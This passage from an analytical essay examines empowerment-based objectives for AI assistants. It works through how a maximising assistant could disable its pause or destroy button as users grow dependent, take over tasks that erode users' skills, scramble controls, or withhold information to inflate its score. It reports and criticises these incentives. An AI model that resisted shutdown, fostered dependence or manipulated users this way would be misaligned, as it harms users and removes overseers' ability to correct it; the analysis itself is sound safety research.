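If the rooms are open, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, and then she stays there. This gives 12 possible histories, plus a thirteenth in which she never enters a room, so her empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Two of those bits concern which room she enters, and the rest come from the timing. The toggles give her 5.3 bits more, so a robot that maximises her empowerment picks them, and she can't get into any room.

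For m toggles, N rooms and T steps, the two scores are:

toggles working = T × log₂(m + 1)

rooms open = log₂(N × T + 1)

The first grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second only with its logarithm, so the margin has no upper limit. The proof guarantees that the toggles score higher whenever they outnumber the rooms, but with four rooms and three steps, even two toggles would be enough, because they score 4.75 bits.

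The next table adds the other measures. It is based on the assumption that she wants each room equally often and goes straight to the one she wants. Effective empowerment is calculated only from each action's effect on the next state, without discounting.

| Score in bits | Toggles work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, toggles frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state measure | 6 | 2.32 |
| Empowerment | 9 | 3.70 |
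| Effective empowerment | 0 | 2 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | −∞ | 2 |

The reachable-state measure ignores the route and counts only end states: 64 settings of the board against the hub and four rooms. It still prefers the toggles, so the result doesn't depend on counting whole histories. Individual power is the logarithm of zero when no goal is attainable. (Adding a goal that the starting state already satisfies, as before, changes the scores to 0 and 2.32.)

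Effective empowerment ranks the two arrangements correctly when the person keeps walking up to blocked rooms, because she has no effect on anything. But if she gets bored, gives up on the rooms and plays with the board, choosing evenly among the seven toggles and waiting, her effective empowerment rises to the full 9 bits. She then scores higher than a person who can get where she wants to go.

A fair objection is that the robot had to choose between the toggles and the rooms. If it could leave both working, a maximiser would do so, because that would allow 804 histories and score 9.65 bits. But opening all four rooms adds only 0.65 bits to the 9 bits the robot scores with them shut. The robot would still open them if that meant disabling one toggle, since the score would be 9.16 bits. If it meant disabling two, the score would drop to 8.60 bits, so the robot would keep all four rooms shut.

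### Most of what a person could control doesn't matter to her

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world in which people pursue them, so the toggles are less contrived than they may look. People care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Someone with N equally likely goals needs at most log₂ N bits to bring about the one she has, however complex the world is. A long enough series of actions can carry far more bits than that, and the extra bits can only affect details that don't matter to her goals.

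*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* calls useless options "barren". An assistant could raise a count of options by giving a person astronomically many ways to rearrange the grains of sand in a desert, or a million new ways to make herself suffer. The paper also gives a less extreme example from a puzzle in which players push boxes onto targets. A helper can push a box into a large room, where the person could later move it to eight spots, or into a corridor, where she could move it to only two or three. Counting options favours the large room, but the targets are in the corridor, and she can't get the box back out of the large room.

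A related weakness is that empowerment doesn't account for *which* states are reachable, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes. If the library robot blocks the reading room and opens a broom cupboard instead, the visitor has the same number of options, so their empowerment doesn't change.

Individual power reflects that exchange if the reading room is in the goal family and the cupboard isn't. If both are goals, it doesn't, because one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires the score to treat all goals alike. For the same reason, individual power also gives the blackout button one bit if the two goals are "electricity on" and "electricity off". Measuring attainment removes the credit for things that no listed goal involves, but it doesn't distinguish important goals from trivial ones.

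### Controls that deliver the wrong thing

The toggles were useless because they had nothing to do with the person's goals, but controls closely tied to her goals can also fail her every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a quantity they call goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and what happens next. It measures how much an observer could learn about her goal from watching what happens.

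Their numbers fit a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. A customer wants each drink half the time. The machine dispenses the drink she asked for nine times in ten and otherwise dispenses nothing. An observer who sees a drink come out learns which one she wanted, which is worth 1 bit, but learns nothing if no drink comes out. Goal revelation is therefore 0.9 bits.

Now someone swaps the pipes behind the panel. The customer still presses "tea" when she wants tea, but nine times in ten she gets coffee. An observer who knows about the swap can work out her goal as well as before, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, even though her chance of getting the drink she wants has fallen from 90% to zero.

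The proof covers any number of goals. Mutual information depends on how distinct the results of pursuing different goals are, and reassigning the results among equally likely goals leaves that unchanged. If pursuing one goal never achieved another by accident, every goal whose result is reassigned becomes unattainable. Empowerment stays at 0.9 bits after the swap, and effective empowerment is also unchanged as long as the customer keeps pressing the buttons as she did. With ζ = 2, however, individual power falls from 0.70 bits to −∞.

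An assistant that maximises one of these information measures has no reason to scramble the controls or to unscramble them. Four buttons can be matched to four results in 24 ways. One arrangement is right for every button and nine are wrong for every button, but all 24 get the same score, so the score doesn't help the assistant choose between them if it has to build the interface from scratch.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that someone who usually attains her goal must reveal at least a certain amount of information about it, and that this goal revelation can never exceed her empowerment. Frequent success therefore implies some empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't indicate whether she attains her goal. With two goals and 90% success, for example, she reveals at least 0.53 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.47 bits of uncertainty from a 10% error rate.

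### A repair that relies on users getting confused

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran into the problem of scrambled controls in *First Contact* while trying to build interfaces that turn signals such as eye movements or hand gestures into commands for a machine. Nobody tells their system what the user wants or which signal should produce which command. They point out that randomly permuting the keys of a keyboard doesn't change how much information each keypress carries about the next state, although hardly anyone could type on that keyboard.

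Their repair adds a second quantity. If X is the user's command, S the situation before it and S′ the situation after it, the score is

I(S; X) + I(X; S′ | S)

The second term is the influence of the command on what happens next. The added first term measures how well the situation predicts the command. It equals H(X) − H(X | S), so it is high when the user sends many different commands overall but sends much the same command each time a situation recurs. Reddy and colleagues assume that people know what to press when an interface is intuitive, and that a confusing one makes them hesitate, guess and experiment. They include H(X) because a user who gave up and always sent the same command would also be perfectly predictable.

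The sum has an awkward property. Written out, it is

H(X) − H(X | S) + H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′) = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

The term that was supposed to penalise noisy commands appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The score is then the entropy of the commands (how varied they are) minus an observer's remaining uncertainty about each command after seeing the situation before and after it. On a keyboard where every key reliably types its own letter, the observer can always tell which key the user pressed, so the score equals the entropy of the keypresses. Pressing keys at random maximises it.

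The score can penalise confusion if commands sometimes have no effect. Suppose someone uses four keys to copy letters from a screen. The four possible letters are equally likely, and each keypress has a 10% chance of doing nothing.

| | Correct letters | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary keys | 90% | 2 |
| Scrambled keys, user presses at random | 22.5% | 1.8 |
| Scrambled keys, user presses the key that used to be right | 0% | 2 |

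With perfectly reliable keys, all three rows would score 2 bits. The last row violates the assumption about users because it describes somebody who confidently keeps making the same mistakes instead of getting confused, as many people would for at least the first few letters.

The method did better in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Reddy and colleagues computed the score for more than 540,000 time steps of recorded use from earlier studies. In four tasks out of five, the score rose with the users' real success, and the average rank correlation was 0.43. They then had 12 people steer a cursor to a target with a mouse whose direction the system had rotated by some angle. The system tried up to 30 angles per person, with ten attempts at each, and searched for the one with the highest score. People did much better with the angles it found than with random ones. This may be partly because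 confused users sometimes got the cursor stuck at the edge of the screen, where further commands would have had little visible effect.

For most participants, the system settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, which moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction to the mouse. A reversed mouse is a scrambled control, and the score didn't rule it out. Participants could cope with it, though. One reported simply doing the opposite of what came naturally, and found 90 degrees the hardest. So the score seems to have favored mappings that people could learn, whether or not they were the expected ones. That is a sensible aim for an artificial limb or a set of hand gestures, where there may be no expected mapping, but it is less sensible where the first wrong press does lasting damage.

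The result also depends on the time span over which the score is measured. In one set of recordings, people played a moon-lander game with an assistant that prevented crashes by ignoring many of their commands. The score was lower for the players who did better when it was measured from one moment to the next. Scoring over such a short span gives the assistant a reason to obey every command, even one that crashes the lander. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured each command's influence on the state at the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later, the relationship turned positive. They could tell which time span worked because they had the players' results. A designer without such results has to know in advance whether people want control over the next moment or over the final outcome.

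Individual power penalises scrambled controls without assuming that users become noisy, but calculating it requires a prediction of which button the customer would press. If the human model predicts that she presses "tea" when she wants tea, swapping the pipes lowers the score. If it predicts that she has noticed the swap and presses "coffee" to get tea, the score stays the same, which is correct if the prediction is true.

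### How many options are too many

The human model matters just as much when every option is useful and correctly labelled. Heitzig and Potham's rule for the best menu size, which gave two doors for the newcomer at the library, comes from a trade-off. With k options, and a person who is e^β times as likely to pick the one she wants as any particular other one,

success rate = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

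individual power = log₂ k + ζ × log₂(success rate)

A further option raises the first term of individual power and lowers the second. The two effects balance at

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

When ζ = 2, the best menu for a person with β = 3 has about 19 options. The table shows how she fares with menus of different lengths.

| Options offered | Empowerment in bits | Success rate | Individual power in bits |
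|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 19 | 4.25 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 147 | 7.20 | 12% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 2% | −1.36 |

Empowerment keeps rising, so an assistant that maximises it would offer as many options as it could.

The row with 147 options comes from an assistant that maximises individual power but assumes her β is 5. Under that assumption, she would succeed half the time and have 5.22 bits. In fact she succeeds 12% of the time and has 1.10 bits, less than she would have with three options. The formula is the same as before, so the whole loss comes from the wrong β in the assistant's model of her.

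If her β were really 5 and the assistant took it to be 3, it would offer 19 options when 147 would be best. She would lose 1.30 bits, the same as in the opposite case, but she would pick what she wanted 89% of the time. A designer who is unsure of β, and who minds more about people getting the wrong thing than about their having too few options, has a reason to guess low.

At the best menu size, the success rate is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ, almost regardless of β. With an exponent of ζ = 2, the assistant keeps adding options until the person gets the wrong one about half the time. A more capable person gets a longer menu and fails about as often. With ζ = 4, a person with β = 3 would get six options and succeed 80% of the time. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 because of its symmetry, but in this setting ζ determines the error rate that the assistant accepts, so a designer may want to consider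 that rate when choosing ζ.

The long menu can be better for her. The drop from 53% to 12% applies only if the thing she wants is on the short menu. If she is equally likely to want any of the 147 things, a menu of 19 contains what she wants only 13% of the time, and her overall chance of getting it is about 7%, against 12% with the full list. The assistant can't solve this by picking the 19 options she is most likely to want, because it forms no belief about which goal she has.

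Organising options better can help the human more than removing some of them. Suppose the assistant arranges 144 options as 12 categories of 12, and she is as reliable at each of the two choices as with any menu of 12. She then finds what she wants 42% of the time, and her individual power is 4.65 bits, almost twice that of the best single list. Empowerment is the same for 144 options however the assistant arranges them. This is an advantage of counting attainment, but the assistant will detect the benefit of categories only if its model of the human reflects how people search through them.

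### What a measure of attainment has to be told

Measuring attainment removes the reward for logs and toggles and penalizes scrambled controls. But it also requires the designer to supply two things that measuring empowerment didn't.

One is a prediction of what the person would do in pursuit of every goal on the list, including goals she has never had. Records of her behaviour can only show how she pursues the goals she does have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accordingly note that their guarantee concerns the modelled human, and applies to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. (They also propose a monitor for deployed systems that uses interaction logs, which avoids some of this but is not meant as an objective.)

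The other is the goal family. The toggles scored badly because no goal involved them. If the list had included every setting of the board as a separate goal, 64 of those goals would have been attainable within three steps, and individual power would have been 6 bits with the rooms blocked and 2.32 bits with the rooms open. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this kind of distortion arises when some goals come in many more variations than others.

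Weighting the goals would help with the toggles, the blackout button and the long menu. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* proposes assigning a probability to each thing people might turn out to value, so options nobody is likely to want count for little. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which the assistant learns such weights from experience, and describe it as a middle ground between their objective and an assistance game. But the more the weights reflect what this particular person seems to want, the more the assistant depends on the guesses about her goals that the objective was meant to avoid.

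## Checking for rewards for dependence on the assistant

The library visitor's empowerment and individual power went up when the robot took over the doors and collected her keys, because both measures describe what she can do while the robot is working. Power that a person exercises through the assistant therefore counts in full, so a door the robot opens at her request is worth as much as one she opens with her own key. If she then loses the key, the score doesn't change, because the robot still opens the door. A maximiser will therefore take the key whenever that helps slightly with something else.

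### Computing the dependence gap

The dependence gap makes the loss of the key visible. For any measure M and state s,

dependence gap(s) = M(s, assistant working) − M(s, assistant inactive)

Both terms start from the same state. To calculate the second term, the designer replaces the assistant's policy with one that does nothing, keeps everything else the same (including which keys the human now holds), and repeats the calculation. The table shows the results for the visitor who has handed in her keys and knows the floor plan. The lobby counts as a goal here, so someone who can't leave it scores 0 rather than −∞.

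| Score in bits | Robot working | Robot broken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable-state measure | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment, if she only ever wants the reading room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment, if she wants each room equally often | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

In the third row, effective empowerment would be a misleading measure of dependence. The breakdown shuts her out of the one room she wants, but her effective empowerment doesn't fall, because her behaviour never varied and so it was already zero bits.

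A large gap isn't necessarily bad. Someone who can't move her arms and steers a robotic one has a large gap simply because the arm is useful. To separate the two cases, the designer also needs her power before the assistant arrived:

gap = (power with it now − power before it came) + (power before it came − power without it now)

The first bracket is what the assistant has added, and the second is what the human can no longer do alone. The library visitor's two keys gave her 1 bit before the robot took over, and in her case each bracket is 1 bit. If the robot had taken over the doors but let her keep her keys, the first bracket would still be 1 bit and the second would be zero. An objective that scores her power with the robot working gives 2 bits in both cases.

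The obvious remedy is to subtract the gap from the score, but subtracting all of it leaves only her power without the assistant. The assistant would then have a reason to cut her a key and none to open a door for her. Subtracting a fraction λ of the gap gives

(1 − λ) × power with the assistant + λ × power without it

which is also her average power if the assistant is out of action a fraction λ of the time. A penalty on dependence and an assumption that the assistant will sometimes fail are, in this simple form, the same thing.

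### Skills that grow and fade

Any reasonable description of the library would include the keys, because they are objects, but a person's skills are easier to leave out. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the human model predicts a person's actions from the current state and her goal, so the assistant's past behaviour can affect her later actions only by changing the state. Suppose an assistant has driven someone everywhere for ten years. If the state doesn't include how well she drives, her calculated power without the assistant is the same as on the first day, even if her driving has worsened, and the second bracket above stays at zero.

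That framework usually models humans with a fixed level of rationality, β. An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), notes that β may instead depend on the state, which would give the assistant a reason to seek states in which the person chooses well. A designer could therefore let β represent skill, and have it rise with practice and fall without it.

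Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, supply a model of how that might work. The person's output depends on a total to which her effort, her skill and the AI's help all contribute. Extra output is worth less and less to her, while each unit of effort costs the same, so she works until the total reaches a level x* at which more effort is no longer worthwhile. In the simplest version, where the contributions just add up,

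effort = x* − skill − help (or zero, if that is negative)

Each unit of help removes a unit of effort. Skill moves up and down a series of levels. It rises at a rate that increases with effort and falls at a constant rate.

For example, suppose x* is 10 and her skill is worth either 2 units or 6. She moves from 2 to 6 at a rate of 0.01 × (1 + effort) per day, and from 6 back to 2 at a rate of 0.03 per day. In the long run, the share of time she spends skilled is the upward rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

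| Units of help | Her effort while unskilled | Share of time skilled | Average total, help included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 75% | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 62.5% | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 40% | 11.2 |
| 8 | 0 | 25% | 11 |

An observer sees only the last column while the AI is running. The first four units of help don't change it, although she is skilled less often. The next three raise it while her skill drops further. It falls only with the eighth unit, when the lost skill lowers it by more than the extra help raises it. Aouad and colleagues prove that such a decline occurs when skill responds more strongly than output to extra help and fades quickly enough, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. They assume that people choose their effort without thinking about future skill, but report that the result also holds for people who do.

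So an assistant that plans far ahead, and whose model of the human includes the human's skill, would notice some of the damage even if it assumed it would always be available to the human. But it would notice only the damage that reduces what it and the human achieve together.

### What experiments have found about lost skill

The evidence on whether people's skills suffer in this way is recent and fairly limited. None of the studies below involved a system trained on an empowerment objective, so they can't show what an assistant that maximises human power would do. They can help in deciding what the human model should contain.

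In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two coding tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They randomly assigned half to work with a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks, and half to work without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). (The paper also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI users were not significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

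Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked about it until they understood it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the differences may partly reflect who they were. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured skill that people failed to gain in an hour rather than the loss of skill they already had.

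*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured people's unaided performance before and after a 20-minute session in which some of them could request help from a simulated AI. Throughout, the 124 participants put six objects in order from a set of clues, and each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. One group paid a small amount per request, another paid nearly twice as much, and a third had no help. The group that paid less per request made twice as many requests, 6.67 against 3.33 on average.

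Between the first phase and the last, people without help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. In the last phase, accuracy was about the same in all groups, but people who had been given cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had been given no help.

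After Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability and independent effort, the number of requests was no longer associated with how much people learned. People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking tended to learn more. On this evidence, a model of the human that subtracts a little skill for every request would be wrong, and it would give the assistant a reason to refuse harmless questions. The model of Aouad and colleagues, in which skill depends on effort, fits better.

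Wu and colleagues also predicted people's unaided performance in the last phase from their performance in the middle phase. For people who had used the AI, the predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute, on an average of 3.42. An assistant that estimates a person's unaided power from logs of their joint work is likely to make the same mistake, and so underestimate the dependence gap. Occasional periods without the assistant would give it better data.

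*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions that require qualification. The paper attributes this difference to the qualification process, which it says selects people who use AI to support their practice and excludes those who use it as a replacement. The study is observational, so it can't rule out that other differences between the two groups explain the result.

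None of this establishes a general decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data mostly record people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can detect new skills forming, but only on a small scale. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. The concern for an empowerment objective requires only that help can leave joint performance unchanged or better while people learn less. A designer therefore can't expect a score measured while the assistant is helping to show that loss.

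### Whether the assistant allows itself to be switched off

Dependence also affects how the assistant treats its own off switch. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who has y bits of power while the assistant is active and x bits while it is not. The dependence gap, d, is y − x. The assistant can give her a working pause button, both a pause button and a button that permanently destroys the assistant, or neither. Each working button adds 1 bit to her power, because she might have goals about whether the assistant is paused or destroyed. The assistant expects her to have it paused at any given step with probability p, and to press the destroy button with probability q.

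A pause button therefore gives her y + 1 bits while the assistant is running and x + 1 bits while it is paused. Without the button she has y bits all the time. For large x and y, Heitzig and Potham conclude that the assistant enables the pause button if

p × γ × d < 1

where γ is the assistant's discount factor per step. If the gap is 1 bit, this always holds, since neither p nor γ can exceed 1. A pause then costs her only as much power as the button gives her. If the gap is 10 bits, the assistant allows pausing only if it expects her to pause it less than about 10% of the time. In a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the limit was about one step in eleven. Below it, the assistant enabled the pause button and disabled the destroy button, unless she was very unlikely to press the latter.

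These figures are probably too generous for large gaps. The proof scores a step at which she has y bits as −y^α, with α negative, whereas the paper's long-term objective uses an exponential. For one person, and with the two parameters for aversion to inequality (between people and over time) set to 1, the objective assigns each step a cost of 2^(−bits), so every bit she loses doubles the cost. With this cost, the assistant enables the pause button if

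(1 − γp) × 2^−(y + 1) + γp × 2^−(x + 1) < 2^−y

and multiplying both sides by 2^(y + 1) turns this into

p × γ × (2^d − 1) < 1

The table compares the two rules, with γ close enough to 1 to ignore.

| Dependence gap | Highest pause probability, published rule | Highest pause probability, exponential cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | no limit | no limit |
| 2 bits | 50% | 33% |
| 4 bits | 25% | 6.7% |
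| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

A gap of 10 bits means she can reliably attain about a thousand times as many goals with the assistant as without it. Under the exponential cost, an assistant in that position would disable the pause button if it expected her to use it on more than about one step in a thousand.

The assistant's own actions affect the gap. Suppose it expects her to pause it 5% of the time. At a gap of 1 bit, it does not disable the pause button. It then takes over her errands one by one because each takeover raises her score, and this widens the gap to 10 bits. Under the exponential cost, it now disables the button, even though nobody has changed the objective or told it to protect itself.

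The condition for allowing the destroy button is stricter because its effect is permanent. At γ = 0.99, the whole future counts for roughly as much as 100 steps, so a single press deprives her of about 100 steps' worth of help. With p at 5%, under the published approximation, the button is allowed only if q is below about 0.5% per step when the gap is 1 bit, and below 0.1% when it is 10 bits. With the exponential cost, a gap of 10 bits and hardly any pausing, the limit is about one press in 400,000 steps.

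This behaviour isn't obviously wrong. Salge and Polani note that a kill switch is often undesirable when a robot is carrying out a vital function. Few people would want a breathing machine to have an off button that visitors could press by accident. Heitzig and Potham also leave open whether such effects are undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it.

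The model's weak point is that the person presses the button with a fixed probability, whatever the assistant is doing. In practice, people mostly switch a machine off because it is doing something wrong, and at such moments she may well have more power without it. The model leaves out this situation, which is what off switches are for, because it assumes that y is greater than x whenever she presses the button.

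### Assuming that the assistant will fail

Heitzig and Potham propose two repairs, both of which change the world model the assistant uses to plan. In the first, the designer adds a chance at each step that the assistant stops working, temporarily or for good, so the assistant has a reason to consider what the person could do alone. This chance doesn't have to match the real failure rate.

The required chance depends heavily on how the objective treats risk. Suppose an assistant can do someone's work for her or teach her to do it. If it does the work, she has 10 bits of power with the assistant and 2 without it, whereas if it teaches her, she has 8 with it and 6 without it. Let f be the discounted share of the future in which the assistant is unavailable.

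An objective that averages bits gives 10 − 8f for doing the work and 8 − 2f for teaching. Teaching wins only if f is above one third, which is far more unreliable than any product that people would accept. With a cost of 2^(−bits), teaching wins if

(1 − f) × 2^−8 + f × 2^−6 < (1 − f) × 2^−10 + f × 2^−2

which holds for f above 1/81, or about 1.2%. In the table, the last two columns convert the expected cost back into bits, by giving the constant level of power that would cost the same.

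| Share of future without the assistant | Doing, average bits | Teaching, average bits | Doing, risk-averse | Teaching, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 1% | 9.92 | 7.98 | 8.17 | 7.96 |
| 5% | 9.60 | 7.90 | 6.22 | 7.80 |
| 40% | 6.80 | 7.20 | 3.31 | 6.86 |

With the risk-averse form, even a 1% share lowers the value of doing the work by almost 2 bits, because the rare times when she has only 2 bits account for most of the loss.

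The share f can be much larger than the chance of failure per step. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rate above 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.99 means more than 1% per step. If the failure is permanent, about half of the discounted future comes after it. That is much more than this example needs, since a rate of about one failure in 8,000 steps already brings f to 1.2%. A designer who follows their suggestion would get an assistant that puts great weight on the human's independence, perhaps more than she would like when she just wants something done.

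Teaching also takes time, which the example has ignored so far. Suppose she has only 4 bits during the lessons, because the work gets done slowly and badly. If f is 5%, it takes five or six later steps to make up for the loss from each step of lessons. If f is 2%, it takes about 31 later steps. Near the threshold, an assistant that discounts the future steeply would therefore still do the work itself.

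Teaching also reduces the loss from a pause. The dependence gap is 8 bits if the assistant does the work and 2 bits if it teaches her. By the exponential rule above, the assistant would disable the pause button if it expected her to use it more than 0.4% of the time with the 8-bit gap, or more than 33% of the time with the 2-bit gap.

The failure assumption works only if the human model includes skill. Otherwise, the assistant would calculate the same unaided power for her whether or not it had taught her. It would still leave her the library keys, since keys are part of the state, but it would have no reason to keep her in practice. The human model should also include how she responds to unreliable help. Aouad and colleagues consider an AI that works only some of the time, and a person who must decide how hard to try before she knows whether it will work. They prove that making the AI more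 capable without making it more reliable can lower her expected output, because she reduces her effort and is less prepared when it fails. An assistant that assumed she would always make her usual effort would overestimate how well she copes when it fails.

If only this assistant can fail in the model, it could protect its score by arranging for a second machine to take over, and the human would depend on that machine instead. This may be reasonable for a hospital's power supply. But if the designer wants her to keep her own abilities, the assumed failure has to include every machine that could replace the assistant.

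For the second repair, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small chance at each step that the assistant becomes permanently corrupted and tries to minimise human power. Suppose the library robot could fit remote-controlled bolts to all the doors and let the visitor keep her keys. If the robot stopped working, the bolts would stay open and her keys would still work, so the failure assumption gives no reason against fitting the bolts. The corruption assumption does give a reason, because a corrupted robot could lock her out.

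In the example of doing or teaching, suppose that an assistant that has been doing her work would leave her with 2 bits if it broke, but could reduce her to 0 if it were corrupted. Suppose also that if it had taught her instead, corruption couldn't take away her 6 bits. Teaching then scores higher than doing if corruption accounts for more than about 0.3% of the discounted future, compared with 1.2% for simple failure.

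An assistant that plans for its own corruption also has a reason to value an off switch, provided that the human is modeled as more likely to press it when things go wrong. The assistant would have to be unable to disable the switch later, because a corrupted assistant would disable it before she could press it. The analysis of the pause and destroy buttons was missing this consideration, and Heitzig and Potham don't redo that analysis with the corruption assumption included.

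## Checking for rewards for changing how the human acts

In the examples so far, the assistant has mostly changed the person's surroundings, such as doors, cups, menus and keys. Its help also changed her skills, but only as a side effect. An assistant can also influence her more directly, by changing what she knows, what she believes about other people, and what she wants. How much it gains from this depends on the measure it maximises.

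### Effective empowerment is higher when people are undecided

The mutual information between a person's action and a later state can also be written as

I(A; S⁺) = H(A) − H(A | S⁺)

The second term can't be negative, so the score for any one moment can't exceed H(A), the entropy of the person's actions. If she has two options that both work perfectly, the later state shows which one she took, and the score equals that entropy. The score is 1 bit if she picks each option equally often, but only 0.29 bits if she picks one of them 95% of the time. In the second case, making the options more reliable can't raise the score above 0.29 bits. Unless the assistant adds new options, it can raise her score only by making her less decided.

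The library robot changed how a person acted by confusing her about the building, but an assistant can also do this without confusing her. Suppose a commuter can take either of two roads to work, and every morning one of them is jammed. An assistant knows which. If it tells her, she takes the clear road 95% of the time, because she is 19 times as likely to choose a road that gets her there on time as one that doesn't. If it doesn't tell her, she has to guess. If it also controls the traffic lights, it could jam the clear road as well and tell her so, leaving her no reason to prefer either road.

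In the table below, each road counts as a separate outcome. The goals for individual power are arriving on time and being at home, where she starts.

| | Told which road is clear | Not told | Told that both are jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving on time | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Effective empowerment in bits | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Empowerment in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual power in bits (ζ = 2) | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0 |

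Effective empowerment more than triples when the assistant withholds the traffic report, and it is just as high when the assistant ruins the good road.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show where these bits come from. They split the information that a person's behaviour generates into what it reveals about her goal and variation that her goal doesn't explain. The commuter wants the same thing every morning, so her behaviour reveals nothing new about her goal, and all of her score comes from the unexplained variation. An assistant can increase that variation by making her act more randomly. It can also make her behaviour reveal more about her goal by making her want different things on different days. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call maximising this kind of information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", because maximising the information needs randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

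Effective empowerment is also summed over time, so staying undecided scores higher than deciding. Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs, and only each action's effect on the next state counts. If she is undecided until she chooses, and then keeps that job for good, the total is 1 bit. If she instead picks one of the two jobs at random every day, each day adds 1 bit, and the total is 10 bits with a discount factor of 0.9.

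Holding fixed how the person responds to each situation during training wouldn't entirely remove the incentive to change how she acts. The assistant can still steer her towards situations in which she tends to dither.

### What the theorem about reward guarantees

The paper that introduced effective empowerment, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, contains a theorem that might seem to rule this out. It links the score to the reward the person obtains:

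√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

Here β is the person's rationality and e is about 2.718. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives a lower bound on the squared average reward:

(average reward)² ≥ (e / β)² × effective empowerment

The average covers many rewards the person might be pursuing, on a scale from 0 to 1. If her effective empowerment is 1 bit (0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the proof), her average reward is at least 0.75 when β is 3 and at least 0.23 when β is 10. The guarantee is weaker for a more rational person (higher β) because she acts on her goals even when little is at stake, so her actions can carry a lot of information without much reward.

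The theorem needs four assumptions. The person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she responds to the true long-run consequences of her actions, given how the assistant behaves. Her possible rewards are spread so evenly that they favour no state in advance. Every state is reachable in the long run. Finally, the horizon is long, with γ close to 1.

The proof first considers the distant future, when the direct effects of the human's action today have worn off. Her action can then be informative about the state at that point only because both depend on what she wants, so the score can't exceed the information that her actions carry about her reward. This information is the entropy of her actions minus the entropy that remains for an observer who knows her reward. If she gains little by choosing well, she chooses almost at random, and a lot of entropy remains. So her actions can be highly informative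 only if choosing well substantially increases her reward.

The first assumption fails for the commuter who hears no traffic report, because she can't respond to true consequences she doesn't know. An observer can tell from her choice of road where she will be in ten minutes, but not what she wants. In the theorem, the assistant can change what her actions lead to but not how she responds, so the proof doesn't cover an assistant that withholds facts, tires her out or argues with her.

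When both roads are jammed, however, she responds exactly as the theorem requires. She knows the consequences are equally bad, so she chooses at random. The guarantee fails because she has a settled goal, whereas the theorem averages over people who want every possible state equally often, including people who would like to be in the traffic jam. The paper acknowledges that other distributions of rewards would need a correction term in favour of the states people are more likely to want. The designer would then have to know something about what people want.

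Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only a minimum reward. With β at 3, an assistant that raises the score from 0.2 bits to 1 bit raises that minimum from 0.34 to 0.75, but the human's actual average reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.8. If the assistant changes what the human wants, the guarantee applies to the rewards she has after the change.

### Empowerment ignores what the person chooses, up to a point

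The commuter's empowerment is 1 bit in every column of the table. Capacity doesn't depend on how she actually behaves, so nothing the assistant tells her can change it. For any given state, then, empowerment neither rewards nor penalises manipulation, and an assistant that lies to her for some other reason loses no reward. The same is true of the reachable-state measure, which models the human as acting at random whatever anyone tells her.

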